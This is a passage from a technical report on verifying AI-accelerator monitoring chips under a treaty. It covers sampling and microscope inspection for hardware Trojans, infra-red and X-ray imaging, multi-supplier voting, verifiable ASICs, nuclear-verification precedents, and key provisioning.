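The parties first draw chips at random from a finished delivery. So that neither side can steer the draw, each picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers and combine them to determine which chips, identified by serial number, go to the laboratory. The draw has to wait until the chips are finished, because a foundry that knew the selected serial numbers in advance could make those chips honestly and alter others.

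The laboratory opens each package and removes the chip's layers one at a time by polishing or etching. A scanning electron microscope shows only the surface of a material, so technicians have to image each layer as they expose it, in many small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer, lines it up with the same layer of the agreed layout and marks the differences. The software has to allow for some differences, such as rounded corners.

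The laboratory can also recover the netlist from the pictures, a process called circuit extraction. Software recognises the transistors and gates and follows the wires between them from layer to layer. The chip industry already has methods for this, as Baker and colleagues point out, because companies take chips apart to find the causes of failures and to gather evidence in intellectual property disputes. If the pictures match a layout that both parties have already checked, extraction is an extra precaution, but it would still be useful to a party that doubts the software used to check the layout.

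The first program a chip runs may also need physical inspection. Malicious start-up code could report the expected hash instead of its own, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning the memory that stores it. The foundry builds the roughly 262,000 bits of Earl Grey's 32-kilobyte ROM into the silicon, so inspectors could try to read them from images of the chip and compare them with the published code.

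Without an agreed layout, inspectors could compare the pictures with a chip that the maker says is genuine, but a Trojan in the masks would be in that chip too. They could instead extract the whole circuit and work out what every part is for, but that would take far longer than looking for differences. An agreed layout gives them a reference that does not depend on the maker's word, provided they have confirmed that it matches the RTL, partly through equivalence checking.

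A confidential copy of the layout would be enough for the two parties to make the comparison, but if the layout is public, any laboratory can buy a chip and repeat it. Outsiders can't yet do this for the OpenTitan chips in Chromebooks, because their layout is not public.

### How reliably inspectors find changes

The slides for *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, describe the main test of the method. It used four chips, made on processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. A red team arranged for each chip to differ from its design file in ten random places. In four places the chip contained a logic cell that was not in the file, and in the other six it contained a different cell from the one in the file. A blue team then tried to find the differences.

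The blue team milled the package open from the back, etched away the silicon and imaged the lowest layer, where the cells are. To find added cells, it searched the areas where the file showed only filler cells, which have no logical function. Vias, the vertical connections between layers, appear as bright dots in the images and revealed the added cells. To find replaced cells, the team compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

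| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 differences among 3.4 million cells. The false alarms are a minor nuisance. Dust and debris on the samples caused many of them, and one person could check all 360 at 28 nanometres in six hours, at a minute each. The misses are more serious, because the team overlooked half of the replaced cells on the most advanced chip. The images covered only the layer that contains the cells, so a complete comparison would also have to include the wiring above it.

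Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find out whether better microscopes would have prevented the misses. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to filter out noise and map its vias precisely. Their software raises an alarm if a cell on the chip fits another type's map better than the map of the type named in the layout. This method missed none of the original differences. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips but more on the 65-nanometre chip, where the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

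Better software was therefore enough to win the original contest. But Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look the same, or almost the same, from the back. The 28-nanometre library contains five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries one pair each, and the 65-nanometre library none. They conclude that the similarity is largely a property of the library, so sharper images of the same kind may not help. The red team picked its replacements at random and evidently chose none of these pairs, but a real attacker could choose more carefully.

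The designers can prevent much of this before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues show that the lookalike cells in a library can be identified systematically, and designers can then set the synthesis and layout software to avoid them. The researchers expect this to increase area and reduce speed only slightly. Treaty parties should run this analysis before they approve the layout, because nobody can replace the cells afterwards.

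Changes in doping are harder to detect. Huang writes that most forms of inspection would miss them, including electron microscopes, X-rays and infra-red light. Dorschel and colleagues are less pessimistic, because special techniques can make doping visible in an electron microscope, but they expect that getting images of consistent quality across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive. Electrical tests and power measurements might reveal some alterations that the images do not. Dorschel and colleagues did not try these methods, and think the best-hidden changes would be hard to detect with them.

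### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips in a large delivery have been altered. A randomly chosen chip is then honest with a probability of 0.99, and n randomly chosen chips are all honest with a probability of 0.99^n. If the verifier wants a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered chip, it needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 299. If only 0.1 per cent of the chips are altered, the verifier needs 2,995.

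The laboratory may also fail to recognise an altered chip. If 1 per cent of chips are altered and imaging catches nine in ten of those, each chip drawn has a 0.9 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, so the verifier must inspect 332 chips instead of 299. This assumes that the laboratory misses chips by accident, for instance because of dust. If the altered part looks exactly like the original, the laboratory will miss it every time, and a larger sample won't help.

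The required number is nearly the same for all large deliveries. Out of a million verification chips, 299 is 0.03 per cent, or about a seventh of the 2,000 chips that fit on one 200-millimetre wafer. Sampling destroys a much larger share of a small delivery. If ten chips in a delivery of 1,000 are altered, the verifier would have to destroy 258 to have the same chance of finding an altered one.

The smallest fraction of altered chips that a verifier needs to detect depends on what a cheat could do with them. A cheat who altered 1 per cent of the verification chips in a fleet of a million accelerators could run 10,000 accelerators without an honest count. If these were H100s running at an assumed 40 per cent of their top speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months. A thousand of them, or 0.1 per cent of the fleet, could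 reach 10^25 in the same time. A treaty that set its limit at 10^25 operations would therefore need the sample of 2,995.

All this concerns alterations that affect only some chips. One chip would in principle be enough to detect an altered mask, although the laboratory would examine several to rule out imaging errors. A mask for small chips usually carries many copies of the design side by side, and an attacker might alter only one, so the inspectors should take a chip from each position. They also need chips from every set of masks the foundry used.

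The samples are large in order to catch chips swapped after manufacture. When a sample is taken matters as much as its size, because a sample taken at the foundry can't reveal a later swap in a warehouse. The parties could take a second sample when the chips reach the data centre, but after that they would have to rely on seals and custody records.

### Shortening the work

Verification chips are cheap, and most of the cost of inspecting a large sample would come from microscope time. Puschner and colleagues took about 34 hours to image 2.1 square millimetres of the 90-nanometre chip. At that pace, imaging one layer of a chip the size of the first HEP version (11.5 square millimetres) would take about eight days. Imaging that layer on 299 chips would take more than six years with one microscope, or about eight months with ten. Imaging the wiring layers would take additional time.

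Memory took up 10.2 square millimetres of the HEP chip. Imaging only the rest would take about 21 hours per chip, so ten microscopes could finish 299 chips in less than four weeks. Memory consists mostly of one small pattern repeated many times, so it may be reasonable to examine it in fewer chips or by a faster method.

An AI accelerator is a much larger job. The biggest measure about 800 square millimetres. At the pace of the 28-nanometre chip in the contest, one layer would take 3.4 years, and the features of a current accelerator are much finer. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They propose to speed up the work in three ways:

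- The laboratory can prepare many copies of the chip, remove the layers of each down to a different depth, and image all the depths at the same time.
- It can image the same layer in several chips at once, which it needs to do anyway to remove noise.
- It can divide up a single layer by using many electron beams or by slicing the chip. Machines that draw masks already have as many as 260,000 beams each, although they write patterns and do not image them.

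Each of these requires more equipment, more destroyed chips or both. Imaging every layer of a 100-layer accelerator, with one chip per layer, would destroy 100 chips, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Because each layer would come from a different chip, the images would show an alteration in the masks, which affects every chip, but could easily miss one that affects only a few. The laboratory would detect an altered chip only if it happened to use that chip to image the changed layer.

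Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning only certain parts, such as a known security module. At the 28-nanometre pace, one layer of a five-square-millimetre block would take about eight days instead of 3.4 years. The inspectors would also have to follow the wires that enter and leave the block, since even a counter that works correctly will give a wrong total if the surrounding circuit feeds it wrong numbers.

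Scanning parts of an accelerator can also help check its speed. If the designer understated it, a verifier that estimates a developer's total compute from the number of accelerators would underestimate the total. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new accelerator with known ones for a rough check. For a more precise check, inspectors would scan the arithmetic circuits and work out how many operations they can perform in each clock cycle.

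### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Sampling never checks the chips that the parties actually use. X-rays and infra-red light could in principle do so.

The sharpest X-ray images come from ptychography. Researchers direct a laser-like beam of X-rays at overlapping spots on the sample and record how the X-rays scatter. A computer then works out which structure would produce those patterns, and repeating the process from many angles gives a three-dimensional image. In *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, Fattaruso reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. Collecting the data took 40 hours, but a stronger beam could in theory cut that to one hour. In a 2025 conference paper, Aidukas and Phillips write that one advantage of X-rays over electron microscopes is that they can image intact chips.

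The beam comes from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, and few of these exist. The Swiss Light Source, where much of this work takes place, recently upgraded its ring, and Holler (2026) describes entirely new optics for this kind of imaging there. A chip would have to travel to such a facility and back, which gives a courier two chances to swap it. Two states could send inspectors along with a few suspicious chips, but not with every chip in a data centre.

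A laboratory version is getting faster. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes an instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that fits inside a modified electron microscope. The electron beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the sample and produces X-rays, which pass through the circuit to a detector outside. With a new detector, the team imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip made with a 130-nanometre process in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours before. The images had a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to show wires 160 nanometres wide.

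This resolution would suit a verification chip made on an older process, but the instrument is still far too slow. The wiring layers in the sample were 3.3 micrometres thick in total, so imaging one square millimetre would take more than three years. Fonseca and colleagues think that two hours per region would have given comparable images, cutting the time to under eight months. Preparing the sample also made the chip unusable, because the team had to grind it down to six circuit layers and a thin film of silicon.

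Infra-red inspection is much cheaper and works on a chip that is already on its circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can still detect some of this light. In Huang's IRIS method, the inspector removes the infra-red filter from a digital camera and shines an infra-red lamp on the back of the chip. The light passes through the silicon and reflects off the lowest metal layers. The signal is weak, so the exposure lasts several seconds. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the chip exposed, as several common types do.

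The images have a resolution of about one micrometre. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is only 0.8 micrometres tall, so IRIS can't show individual gates, although the brightness of an area partly indicates what it contains. Larger structures, such as memory blocks and the circuits that drive the chip's connections, are clearly visible.

| Method | Finest detail | State of the chip afterwards | Best use |
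|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscope | Individual cells and vias | Destroyed | Comparing a random sample with the layout |
| X-rays at a synchrotron | 4 nm | Intact in principle | Close study of a few suspicious chips |
| X-rays in a laboratory | 75–80 nm | Ground down and unusable | Small regions of chips made on older processes |
| Infra-red light | About 1,000 nm | Intact and still on its board | Checking the large blocks of every chip |

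Huang suggests combining IRIS with a self-test to detect small Trojans. The test would mix data from the chip's normal operation into a checksum, so that a Trojan would need extra circuits to fake the correct result. The more data the test includes, the larger these circuits have to be, until they become visible in infra-red. Huang estimates that a few bits would be enough at 28 nanometres. The estimate is rough, and nobody seems to have tested it against a capable attacker, who might scatter the Trojan's circuits across the chip so that they don't form one visible patch.

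### A chip built for infra-red inspection

The Baochip-1x is a security chip, about four millimetres on a side, from Huang's Betrusted project. *Baochip-1x*, by Huang, who blogs as bunnie, explains that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chip on a 22-nanometre process. The chip has a random number generator, protected key storage and counters that only go up, all of which a verification chip needs. Crowd Supply, which sells a board with the chip, describes a package with a polished back for infra-red inspection. The board costs about $9, compared with about $600 for Huang's earlier FPGA device, but buyers cannot compile the processor themselves, as they could with the FPGA. Huang announced in *Our Campaign Has Launched!* on 2 March 2026 that the board was available to order.

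The chip is only partly open. The source code of the circuits that compute on data is public, but the internal data bus, part of the USB connection and the analogue blocks are closed. Huang argues that the closed parts only pass data along and that users can test whether the same data comes out at the other end. He admits that this cannot rule out a backdoor. Huang could afford to make the chip because the memory company Crossbar let him add his own processors to unused space on a chip it was developing. Crossbar's own closed ARM processor is also on the silicon, and an auditor would have to confirm that it stays off in chips sold as the Baochip-1x.

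In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), bunnie uses the chip to show what infra-red images can establish about memory. Hidden memory is useful to an attacker because secure boot can't check it. A few extra kilobytes would not noticeably change the chip's size or power consumption, and software could not find them if they stayed switched off until they received a secret code. They would be obvious in infra-red, because even the smallest memory block is large compared with the resolution and an inspector can check the number of blocks against the source code. The columns within each block are also visible.

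Huang thinks an attacker who can modify the memory design at the foundry might be able to add a row to an existing memory block, and that the chance of seeing the added row in infra-red is about even. The row would hold at most a few dozen bytes, which is too little for much malicious firmware but enough for a copy of a key. An inspector who suspected an added row could check with an electron microscope. The images in Huang's analysis came from an expensive laser instrument, and he says a home-made setup shows many of the same details less clearly.

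The parties to a treaty could combine the two approaches, using electron microscopes to compare the logic of a few hundred sampled chips with the layout, and infra-red cameras to check the large blocks of every chip they install. The cameras would detect a substitute chip whose blocks are arranged differently, but not a near-copy with a few altered gates.

An exposed back also makes the chip easier to attack. A prover that houses the chip could try to read the chip's registers optically, as HEP's researchers did with other chips. Huang's users have no reason to attack their own devices, but a verification chip needs protection from the party that houses it. The parties would therefore have to take the infra-red images before closing the tamper-protected enclosure. They could keep the images and compare the chip with them whenever a repair requires opening the enclosure.

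## Depending less on any one manufacturer

Even a careful laboratory can miss altered doping or a cell that looks like another. Designers can reduce the damage by designing the verification chip so that no single manufacturer can falsify its reports alone. They can load the circuit after manufacture, compare chips from several suppliers, use a slow trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one, or use processors made before the agreement.

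### Loading the circuit after manufacture

An FPGA leaves the foundry as a grid of nearly identical cells with no fixed function. Each cell contains a small table that the user fills in, and programmable switches connect the cells. The user's circuit is therefore defined by a file, which the parties can hash and compare with the agreed version. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on FPGAs. They think the uniform grid might be easier to inspect for alterations. They also suggest varying the configuration without changing its logic, which is how Huang's Betrusted guards against a dishonest foundry.

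Suppose a foundry rigs one cell in a grid of 84,000, and the gate that decides whether to accept firmware is placed in a random cell. The gate has a 1 in 84,000 chance of landing on the rigged cell. Real placement programs scatter gates less evenly, which improves the attacker's odds.

Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University has built a whole computer on this principle. In *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (2019), he explains that he wants to be able to attribute everything the machine does to source code he can read. The machine also has to be self-hosting, meaning it can compile its own software and build its own FPGA configuration. Somlo uses open tools because it is hard to get the full source code of the FPGA vendors' tools (*Building a Trustworthy Computing Platform*, 2019).

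Somlo (2019), in *Field Stripping a Weapons System*, sets out the steps:

1. On an ordinary PC, he checks a C compiler with Wheeler's double-compiling method.
2. He uses that compiler to build the open FPGA tools and an operating system for the new machine.
3. The tools turn the source code of a RISC-V computer into an FPGA configuration.
4. He loads the configuration and starts the machine, which then rebuilds the configuration, the operating system and the applications itself.

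After that, he no longer needs the PC. By 2023 the machine could do all this on an FPGA from the American company Lattice, with a 50-megahertz processor and 512 megabytes of memory. *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (Somlo, 2023) describes the machine as the slowest computer that can still start Fedora 37, a version of Linux.

The "almost" in the title refers to the FPGA's silicon, which remains closed. Somlo argues that a foundry could at worst make the machine stop working, because it cannot know where the security-critical parts will be. In an online discussion of the project started by the user caned, a commenter objects that the FPGA could contain a hidden processor able to read and change the configuration. This objection is serious because the circuit that loads the configuration is fixed and handles the entire file, so an attacker who sabotages that circuit does not have to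 guess where anything is. Random placement makes the counter harder to recognise in the file, but not impossible.

Inspectors should therefore examine the loading circuit most closely. The parties could also buy FPGAs through ordinary distributors without mentioning the treaty. A manufacturer could then sabotage them only by tampering with its whole output, which any other customer might notice. However, FPGAs complicate secure boot because anyone who can replace the configuration can replace the circuit, so something outside the grid has to check the configuration file before it loads.

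### Comparing chips from several suppliers

OpenTitan's chip runs two copies of its processor in lockstep, but both copies come from the same foundry. Petrie and Aarne propose using guarantee processors from different manufacturers. These processors would run the same instructions and compare their outputs on the device. With three processors, the device would use the majority output.

Suppose that each of three suppliers has a probability of 0.1 of delivering a compromised chip, independently of the others. The probability that at least two chips are compromised is

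3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The parties could instead require all three chips to agree before the accelerator may run. An attacker would then need all three to approve forbidden work, which has a probability of 0.001. But one bad chip would be enough to halt the accelerator, and the probability of at least one bad chip is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

| Chips that must approve | Attackers can approve forbidden work | Attackers can halt permitted work |
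|---|---|---|
| The only chip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.271 |

A verifier would prefer unanimity, while a prover would worry about the last column. Petrie and Aarne also warn that extra processors may make an accelerator easier to sabotage through a single compromised processor. This risk matters less in a treaty that only requires recording and checking, because a disagreement would lead to an inspection, not a shutdown. Each chip could then sign its own report and the verifier could compare them, so the device would not need a voting circuit, which would be one more part to trust.

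These figures assume that the chips have nothing important in common. If three foundries make the same open design, every chip will contain the same mistakes in the RTL. They may also share a synthesis program or a purchased memory block. Suppose there is a probability of 0.05 that something they share has a flaw that lets an attacker control all three. The probability that an attacker controls a majority is then

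0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028 ≈ 0.077

This is almost three times the earlier figure. Under the unanimity rule, the probability that an attacker can approve forbidden work rises from 0.001 to about 0.051. Adding suppliers cannot bring either figure below 0.05. Three separate designs would reduce the shared risk, but auditors would have to read all three, and the design teams could still misunderstand an ambiguous specification in the same way.

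Suppliers may also cooperate. Baker and colleagues expect a comparison of devices from different suppliers to reveal backdoors only if the attackers have not coordinated them. Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016), in *Verifiable ASICs*, consider collusion a distinct possibility because there are so few advanced foundries. (An ASIC is a chip made for one particular application.)

Between two rival states, the chips are not equally likely to be compromised. Suppose one chip comes from the United States, one from China and one from a third country. If each state controls its own supplier, either government can make the American and Chinese chips disagree, and the third chip's output then determines the result. The parties then depend on the third country's foundry almost as much as if they had used its chip alone.

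Voting does not prevent espionage, since a chip can leak data while voting correctly. With three chips, the probability that at least one could leak data is 0.271, compared with 0.1 for a single chip. The prover should therefore restrict each chip's communications separately.

### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

Wahby and colleagues propose a way to use a modern foundry without trusting it. The untrusted foundry makes a fast chip that does the work and produces a proof of each result, and a trusted foundry makes a slow chip that checks the proofs. The alternative, making the whole chip at an old but trusted foundry, can be extremely inefficient. They put India's 800-nanometre technology, for example, at 10^8 times worse than the best available, measured by area multiplied by energy.

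The check has to take less work than the computation. To see how this is possible, let f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and suppose the fast chip returns 11 as the sum of the four values of f where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The fast chip sends the formula for g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 2 + 7x. The slow chip confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 11.
2. The slow chip picks a random x, say 5, and works out g(5) = 37. The fast chip sends the formula for f(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The slow chip confirms that the values for y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 37.
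3. The slow chip picks a random y, say 4. The formula gives 71, and the slow chip calculates f(5, 4) itself to confirm this.

If the fast chip had reported 12, it would have had to send a false formula for g, such as 2 + 8x. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random x. The fast chip then has to justify another false sum in the next step, and the slow chip's own calculation exposes it at the end. The slow chip calculates f once instead of four times, and with 20 variables it would do so once instead of about a million times.

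A real computation consists of many layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip's random questions reduce a statement about the last layer to one about the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs, which the slow chip already has. The chips do all arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, 2^61 − 1 in the researchers' cost estimates. For 20 layers of 1,024 operations each, by their formula, the chance of accepting a wrong result is less than one in two quadrillion.

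The overhead is high. Wahby and colleagues estimated it from simulations and circuit synthesis, with the slow chip on a 350-nanometre process and the fast one on a 45-nanometre process. A multiplication takes about a thousand times as much energy on the older process, but producing the proofs uses up most of the newer process's advantage. On large number theoretic transforms, a relative of the Fourier transform, the pair of chips performed two to three times better than a trusted chip working alone. On elliptic-curve multiplication, which many digital signatures use, the pair did about twice as well as the trusted chip when several hundred multiplications ran in parallel. The gain requires a gap of more than a decade between the two processes and a computation with tens of thousands of arithmetic operations.

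The slow chip also needs secret data prepared in advance for every proof. At 10,000 proofs a second, this data would fill a 10-terabyte hard drive each day, and someone the owner trusts would have to deliver each new drive. Preparing the data takes more work than the original computation, so it is worthwhile only if thousands of slow chips can reuse the data. The cost comparison leaves this work out, as Wahby and other colleagues acknowledged in a 2017 paper (abstract in the online library of CPS-VO, a research network). In a treaty, the two parties would also have to agree on who prepares the drives.

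The method suits some parts of a verification chip better than others. Hashing consists mostly of operations on individual bits, and expressing these takes a very large number of additions and multiplications. AI training mostly involves multiplying matrices, which can be checked much more simply. To test whether C is the product of A and B, the slow chip picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, instead of the 69 billion needed to recompute C. But the chip would have to allow for rounding, and a dishonest prover could hide small errors within that allowance.

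A correct proof also doesn't show whether the fast chip did anything else, such as sending the inputs to a spy. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one. That assumption doesn't hold for an AI accelerator, which has to exchange data with thousands of others, and a treaty is largely about work that the prover has not declared. The technique is therefore more promising for building a faster verification chip than for checking the accelerator directly.

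### How nuclear inspectors approached the problem

Since the late 1980s, arms-control researchers have been working on equipment that two rivals can both trust. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, past treaties between Washington and Moscow dealt mainly with missiles and bombers, partly because it was difficult to verify the dismantling of warheads without revealing their design. Radiation from a warhead can identify it, but also contains information about the amount and arrangement of its nuclear material. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that many people think the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits disclosing such information.

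The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why it is hard to build. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device cannot leak the measurements even if it malfunctions, and the inspector must be sure that the host has not hidden a switch that turns a "fail" into a "pass". The inspector would like to take the device apart after the measurement, but it may still contain the host's secrets.

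Some barriers check agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the warhead with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead known to be genuine. Inspectors could choose that warhead at random from a deployed missile. A template allows simpler detectors and measurements that take minutes instead of hours, but it is itself secret and someone has to store it.

The UK–Norway Initiative, launched in 2007, was the first project in which a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons developed an information barrier together. Its first prototype detected cobalt-60, a radioactive but politically harmless substitute for weapons material. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The partners built their own modules from commercially available parts and published the circuit diagrams and software. Both sides could question every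 part of the design they developed together, but that did not include the silicon of the commercial microcontroller that processed the data.

Random selection of equipment can help with what remains. Suppose the host supplies 20 identical detectors. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and five others to take home and dismantle, so the detector used on the warhead never leaves the host's site. If the host rigs all 20, the inspector will find out, provided dismantling reveals the change. If it rigs only one, the inspector has a 5 per cent chance of using it. The host's best choice is to rig three, which gives about an 8 per cent chance that the inspector measures with a rigged detector and takes home only honest ones. A host that kept doing this over several inspections, with a fresh set of detectors each time, would probably be caught.

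Kütt and Glaser write that after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a barrier that satisfied both sides, and they blame a lack of trust in the electronics. One American system contained five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. The researchers' own 2015 barrier used an FPGA board with open software, but its processor, FPGA configuration and circuit diagram were proprietary.

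### A detector made from an Apple IIe

Their next prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that a processor this limited leaves little room for hidden functions, and that nobody in the 1970s would have sabotaged it to defeat a warhead inspection decades later. The chip is also exceptionally well understood, since enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors.

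The detector registers gamma rays, and the computer sorts them by energy into 256 channels and then into 12 broad bins. It compares each bin's count M with the template's count T by calculating

χ² = sum of (M − T)² / T over the 12 bins

If the template has 400 counts in a bin and the new measurement has 440, that bin adds 40² / 400 = 4 to the total. The object passes if the total stays below a limit the two parties negotiated. The program is about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement of 262,144 gamma rays takes two to three minutes.

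Kütt and Glaser tested the device with cobalt-60 as the genuine object and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the totals for the two objects were clearly separate. The test shows that a 6502 is fast enough, but not that a government would accept the device near a real warhead.

The argument from age only works if the processor is old. Companies still make the 6502, and a counterfeiter could put a modern chip in an old package. At the transistor density of an H100, a chip the size of the 6502, about 17 square millimetres, would hold well over a billion transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the parts or using X-ray microscopy to compare them with the known circuit. The comparison should be much easier than for a modern chip, because the 6502 was made with a feature size of eight micrometres, large enough to see with an ordinary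 optical microscope. The rest of the device needs checking too, including the modern circuits on its two added cards.

Others have looked for ways to test the detector or avoid trusting its electronics. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) uses fuzz testing on a working gamma-ray detector, trying many unusual inputs or settings to provoke suspicious behaviour. Like other tests, fuzz testing could miss a switch that responds only to a long secret code. In a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, radiation passes through the warhead and then hits a metal foil whose composition only the host knows. The inspector compares the foil's response with its response for a reference warhead, but cannot work out the warhead's design from it. The electronics therefore never receive the design in readable form. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams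 and Electric Cryptography* (2026) contributes to this research.

### From warheads to data centres

The nuclear work is more useful to AI negotiators for its procedure than for any device. Baker and colleagues recommend much the same combination of joint vetting, supervised manufacture and random dismantling for AI verification devices. AI verification can also adopt the nuclear work's pass-or-fail reports. Ansari thinks the goal for AI hardware should be evidence of tampering comparable to what international nuclear inspectors rely on, because absolute protection against a state is unrealistic.

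A network tap would produce far more data than Kütt and Glaser's computer handles. Their computer reads about 2,000 gamma-ray pulses a second, at one byte each. A network tap is expected to produce 100 gigabytes a second, which is 50 million times as much. A processor running at one megahertz, like the 6502, would receive 100,000 bytes every clock cycle. Taps on the links between individual accelerators would have to handle terabytes a second.

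A slow detector can measure a warhead for longer, because the warhead keeps emitting the same radiation. But traffic between accelerators lasts only an instant, so a slow chip can't capture all of it. If a faster component selects samples for the slow chip, the parties have to trust that component not to skip incriminating traffic.

The conditions of use differ as well. Inspectors might need a few dozen warhead detectors and could watch each one for the few minutes it runs, whereas a million verification chips would have to run for years in the prover's buildings. A warhead detector can also keep the same program indefinitely, and Kütt and Glaser are considering storing it on punched cards. Rules on AI will probably need updates, so the verification chips' programs may have to change.

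A 6502 could still do a small part of the job. It could add batch totals to an 84-bit counter thousands of times a second, although it has no protected storage for keys and would probably need minutes to sign a report. If a treaty required voting to take place on the device, a 6502 could compare short reports from three modern chips and pass on the majority result. The parties could then check the voting circuit transistor by transistor, while the modern chips handled the traffic.

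## Keys, firmware and physical custody after manufacture

A verification chip that matches its agreed layout exactly can still be compromised to favor one party. Whoever loads its keys, whoever signs its firmware, and the prover, which keeps the chip in its own building for years, could each cheat without a hardware Trojan. For example, a copy of the chip's signing key would be enough to forge its reports.

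### Giving the chip its keys

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* explains how a chip gets its identity after it leaves the foundry. Factory equipment writes a serial number and several unlock codes into the chip's one-time programmable memory. The chip can then travel to the packaging firm locked, so it runs nothing until someone enters the right code. At the firm, a local server with a hardware security module signs a certificate for the chip's public key and sends a copy to an online registry. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the serial number also goes into the chip's cryptographic identity. Inspectors who followed a chip through the factory by its serial number could therefore link later reports to that chip.

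Either the server or the chip can generate the secrets behind the public key. If the server generates them and sends them encrypted to the chip, whoever controls the server can keep a copy, and examining the chip would not reveal this. If the chip generates them with its own noise source, only the public key has to leave the chip. Treaty parties should insist on chips that generate their own secrets.

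The firmware that runs during this step could still leak the secrets or choose predictable ones. The chip accepts only signed provisioning firmware, so the parties can agree on its source code and check that the factory uses that version. The server's operator could also sign a certificate for a key that was never in any chip, and a program on an ordinary computer could then use that key to pass as a verification chip. To catch this, inspectors can compare the number of certificates with the number of chips that leave the packaging firm. They should also watch the destruction of rejected chips, because the operator could otherwise reuse a rejected chip's serial number for a false certificate.

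OpenTitan's procedure does not require trusting the foundry or the packaging firm with secrets, but it relies on the two not conspiring to defeat the test the server uses to recognise a genuine chip. That assumption is weak if both firms answer to the same government. Other designs have similar weak points. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, factory equipment also programs the chip's fuses, and a hardware security module endorses the chip's identity. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that third parties can compare the tables. A false certificate would then have to get past both parties' inspectors.

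### The keys behind the boot code

Nobody can change the ROM code after manufacture, but the keys it uses to check signatures are stored separately, in one-time programmable memory. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the factory writes them there so that chips for different customers can accept signatures from different signers. The memory holds four keys for each of two signature schemes, one for testing and three for normal use.

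Two chips with identical silicon can therefore accept firmware from different organisations, and microscope images of one would not show which keys are in the other. However, software can read the key slots, so the parties could have every chip report a hash of them during provisioning and reject any chip whose hash differs from the agreed one.

The Silicon Creator can also revoke a key in the field, for instance after a theft, and nobody can reverse this. A chip with all its production keys revoked would presumably not start. OpenTitan requires ROM_EXT, the second program to run, to stop the owner's software from changing the state of the keys. Whoever signs ROM_EXT can still change that state and could do so to shut down chips.

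### Reproducible firmware and public logs

The firmware hash in an attestation report is of little use unless the verifier knows which source code produced it. The parties should require reproducible builds and sign only after each has compiled the agreed source and got the same hash. If one party supplied the compiled file and the other just signed it, the supplier could include a backdoor that is not in the source. If both parties used the same sabotaged compiler, their hashes could still match, but Wheeler's double-compiling method can help detect the sabotage.

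Treaty parties should sign firmware offline, because a government could pressure a cloud provider under its jurisdiction. OpenTitan's *Signing Guide* demonstrates offline signing, and also describes how developers log in with a project account and have a Google cloud service sign test firmware.

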